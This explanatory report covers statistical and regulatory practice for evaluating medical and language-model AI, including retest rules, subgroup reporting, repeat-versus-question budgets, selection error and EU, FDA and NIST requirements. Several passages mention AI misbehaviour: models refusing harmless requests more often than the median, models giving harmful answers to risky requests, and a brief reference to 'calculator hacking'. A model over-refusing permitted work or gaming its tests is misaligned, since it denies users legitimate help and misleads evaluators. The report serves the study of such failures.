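Tests at other hospitals, or on last month's conversations, come after that. They cost more because someone has to supply the right answers, so they are hardly worth paying for if the model has already failed in its original setting. The search for severe failures can follow, but at the start the evaluator should decide which findings would stop a release and reserve money for the search, since the earlier tests may otherwise use up the budget.

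After release, the developer needs a rule for when to test again. In the clinic where the model should err on 20% of patients, staff might check 100 predictions a month and retest the model whenever they find more than 28 errors. Chance would then cause a false alarm about once in four years. If the error rate rose to 30%, staff would have a 62% chance of noticing in the first month and an 86% chance of noticing within two months. Some changes should trigger a retest regardless of the error count, such as a new scanner, new instructions for the grader, a new tool for a chatbot or a retrained model.

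The first year after a device is authorised deserves the most attention. Mirugwe cites a study of the 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them were recalled, mostly for diagnostic errors, and 43% of the recalls came within that first year.

### How often studies report results by group

Published studies of medical AI rarely include the first row of the table. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 392 reported the number of patients by sex, age or race and ethnicity. Only 77, or 14% of the 545, reported both those numbers and the product's performance for each group. Only 8 reported both for race and ethnicity.

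Neither more recent studies nor manufacturer-funded ones were significantly more likely to include results by group. These are journal articles, many by researchers with no tie to the manufacturer, so they don't show what companies told regulators in private. But the rules don't oblige companies to publish that evidence. Disclosure about training data is poor too. Mirugwe cites a review in which fewer than 30% of authorised devices came with a description of the people in their training data, although this has been changing.

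An overall figure can hide a great deal. Walston and colleagues calculate the worst performance that a group could have without changing the overall figure:

worst possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / share of the group

One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and 47% of the patients were women. If all the missed cases were women, the product's sensitivity for women would be 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, it could be zero. These calculations assume that each group's share of the patients with the disease is the same as its share of all patients, because sensitivity is measured only on patients with the disease. These are worst cases, not estimates, but a buyer who has only the overall figure can't rule them out.

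Many studies are also too small for anyone to analyse their results by sex later. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points, an evaluator needs about 139 people with the disease in each group. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, the evaluator would need to test about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets that Walston and colleagues examined may be too small to analyse by sex. Even 139 cases per group are few for comparing men and women, because the difference in sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

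### Dividing a budget between questions and repeats

Evaluators of language models have to choose between asking more questions and asking the same questions more often. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the best number of repeats. Let N be the number of questions, R the number of answers to each, C the cost of preparing a question and c the cost of one answer. Then

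budget = N × (C + R × c)

variance of the score = (between + within/R) / N

where "between" and "within" are the variances between and within questions, as in the earlier formula for the standard error. Multiplying the two lines removes N:

variance × budget = (between + within/R) × (C + R × c)

The budget is fixed, so the evaluator wants the right-hand side to be as small as possible. Only two of its terms depend on R. One, between × R × c, grows with more repeats, and the other, within × C/R, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

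best R = √(within × C / (between × c))

In the earlier test with two kinds of question, which the model got right 90% and 50% of the time, the variance was 0.17 within questions and 0.04 between questions. If a question costs ten times as much as an answer, the best number of answers per question is √(0.17 × 10/0.04) = 6.5, so six or seven. The table shows what a budget equal to the cost of 1,600 answers would buy.

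| Answers per question | Questions | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 3.8 points |
| 3 | 123 | 2.8 points |
| 6 | 100 | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 80 | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 53 | 3.0 points |

The exact number hardly matters. Anything from three to ten answers does nearly as well as six.

The variances matter much more. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model either always solved or always failed about 80% of the problems, so repeats added little information. The variance within problems was only 0.28 times the variance between them, compared with about four times in the example above. At a cost ratio of ten, the best number of answers per problem is 1.7. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%. These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature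 of 0.3, and a higher temperature would make repeats more useful.

Comparing two models on the same questions cancels much of the variance between questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of the standard error from run to run. The variance between runs is then at least four times the variance between questions, and the formula gives six or more repeats at the same cost ratio. Evaluators should therefore usually add questions when measuring one model's score, but consider more repeats when testing which of two similar models is better. Two or three runs in a small pilot are enough to estimate the variances roughly.

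The pilot also prevents the common mistake of treating repeated runs on the same problems as independent results. Five runs on 99 problems produce 495 results, and Zhou and colleagues found that treating them as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking were too close to separate.

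An evaluation can repeat some questions more than others. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a short first round, after which each question gets further repeats in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. The standard deviation is 0.3 for a question that the model gets right 90% of the time and 0.5 for one it gets right half the time, so of 80 further repeats, the first question would get 30 and the second 50. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, also divide a fixed budget between tasks and repeats. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 answers per model, their intervals were typically 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

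An evaluator sometimes runs out of questions before spending the whole budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* describes an experiment on a large multiple-choice benchmark in which a strategy of always adding questions stopped reducing error once it had used them all. A pilot study that also considered new wordings and repeats led to roughly half as much error.

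These formulas make an average more precise, which is the wrong aim when searching for rare failures. If a model refuses a dangerous request in all three first-round runs, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the formulas assign that request no more runs. But a model that complies 5% of the time would still refuse all three times in 86% of such rounds. The budget for testing severe failures should therefore be set separately from this calculation.

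### Choosing the best of several models

When a developer tests several models and releases the one with the best score, that model will usually do worse on the next test. Suppose that 20 versions of a model all give harmful answers to 5% of risky requests, and the developer tests each on 400 requests. The measured rates will have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, and the lowest will typically be about 3%. If the developer releases that version, its measured rate on the next test will be back at about 5%. This *selection error* grows with the number of versions and shrinks with the size of the test. The same effect explains why Jordan's best training runs lost their lead on new photographs.

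Besides luck, selection error can come from choosing a model based on only one kind of request. The safest model on requests about weapons may not be the safest on requests about fraud.

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) measures the effect of choosing a baseline after seeing the test results, using routers, which are programs that send each request to one of several models. Researchers often compare a router with the best single model, and one major benchmark picks that model from the test results, which no company running a service could do. The paper compares this model with one chosen on separate data. The *selection cost* is the second model's rate of harmful answers minus the first's. It can't be negative, because the first model always has the lowest rate on the test, so only its size is informative.

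The main data were the answers of 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. With a random split of the requests, the model chosen beforehand had a higher rate of harmful answers than the best model in hindsight, by 0.3 percentage points with two models to choose from and 3 points with all 44. Holding out whole categories, so that the test requests were of a new kind, raised these gaps to 4.5 and 11.3 points. With all 44 models, the best model in hindsight for each held-out set gave no harmful answers, while the model chosen beforehand gave them to 11.3% of requests.

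The largest figure depends heavily on the grader. Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either of two judges flagged it. With only one of the judges, the loss from choosing among 44 models fell from 11.3 points to 1.2. With two models to choose from, the loss was still much higher for new categories under either judge, at 2.9 or 4.3 points compared with 0.2. The copyright category accounted for much of the difference.

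Selection error was smaller on the other collections of requests. Bhatti and Vaddina examined seven collections in all, and on three of them the increase under new categories met the criterion they had registered in advance. On three of the other four, some models gave no harmful answers, which left little room for selection error. On the six collections besides the main one, the selection error from choosing between two models was below 1 point even with new categories. The study is good evidence that selection error can be large when the requests change, but 11 points is not typical.

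Developers can avoid the error by choosing a model on one set of requests and reporting its score on another, preferably one that includes some kinds of request not used to choose it. They should also check whether the chosen model has other unwanted traits. For example, the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

A public test set becomes less useful as developers train on it or tune their models to it. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST started a programme in July 2026 to test models on data it keeps secret from their developers. The first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme is not yet a general test of harmful behaviour.

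### What official bodies ask for

Articles 10 and 15 of the EU's AI Act set rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Under Article 10, training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, as free of errors as possible, and suited to the place where people will use the system. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

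These articles cover gaps between groups and some distribution shifts. They set no numerical thresholds and no rules for how often to repeat a measurement or how to check a grader. Mirugwe calls the Act the most demanding pre-sale regime, but notes that it doesn't yet specify trials to test whether patients fare better.

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to the international network's guide, the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have three properties. *Internal validity* means that the result comes from the model's behaviour and not from a fault in the test. *External validity* means that the result also holds in real conditions, and *reproducibility* means that others can get the same result. These properties address the test environment, run-to-run variation and, in principle, distribution shift.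 The chapter covers large-scale risks, so a moderately higher error rate for one group of users is mostly outside its scope.

The US FDA issued draft guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. It covers the whole life of a device and includes an example of a model card, which is a short summary of how a model works and how well it performed. The FDA's website still labelled the guidance a draft, not for implementation, in July 2026.

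The FDA has finished a narrower document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer can use such a plan to describe future changes to a model and the tests for each one. This helps with retraining, but a concept shift can make a model worse even when nobody has changed it. Walston and colleagues add that FDA authorisation shows that a product works for its intended use but doesn't show that it is safe for each group of patients.

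In January 2026, NIST published a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models with benchmarks that are run and graded automatically. NIST acknowledges in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that such tests can't meet every aim of an evaluation. These tests measure performance on a fixed set of questions, so they miss changes in what users ask and anything that happens after release. NIST's separate work on statistical models deals with the variation between and within questions.

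The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft. Its members want evaluators to check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample, make test conditions resemble real use, and balance the number of questions and repeats against the cost. But their guide excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. It therefore leaves out most of the search for rare failures, as well as the misbehaviour that OpenAI tried to forecast.

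A developer who follows only one of these bodies will miss several rows of the table. Medical regulators focus more on patients and data, while the guides for language models cover graders and repeated runs more fully. Hospitals could borrow from the language-model guides by measuring the same patient twice, and chatbot developers could borrow from medical regulators by reporting failures for each group of users.

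### Are nine tests too many?

A small hospital can't afford nine studies of every program it buys, and long lists of tests have drawbacks even for a rich company. If an evaluator splits a fixed number of cases evenly among nine tests, each result has three times the standard error of a single test that used all the cases. More tests also raise the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent thresholds and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a good model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Developers who often have to dismiss false alarms may also dismiss a real failure. They can also train for the tests on a published list, and evaluators may be less inclined to look for anything else.

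These are good reasons to give some rows less effort, but not to ignore any. Some of the checks take little work. Checking what the outcome column measures takes an afternoon, and comparing it with a second measure of illness would have exposed the error in the program that used medical costs as a measure of need. Putting 100 requests to a chatbot five times each requires only 500 answers. An evaluator can leave out a test that takes too much work and say so, which at least keeps readers from mistaking an unmeasured error for a small one.

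Evaluators can also handle false alarms by letting only a few thresholds block a release and testing again on new cases when any of the others fails. If all 20 thresholds can block a release, a false-alarm rate of 0.25% on each keeps the overall rate at about 5%, but the tests then need more cases to detect a real problem.

US agencies are trying both ready-made checklists and tailored evaluations. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports a plan for "guidelines and checklists" that other agencies can adopt. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own goals. A ready-made list keeps an inexperienced buyer from forgetting something obvious. A tailored evaluation wastes less money, but the organisation must know which errors to worry about.

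Neither approach helps with a failure that nobody has imagined. Before GPT-5.1, no list would have included calculator hacking. Part of the budget should therefore pay people to use the model without a script and to read users' complaints after release.
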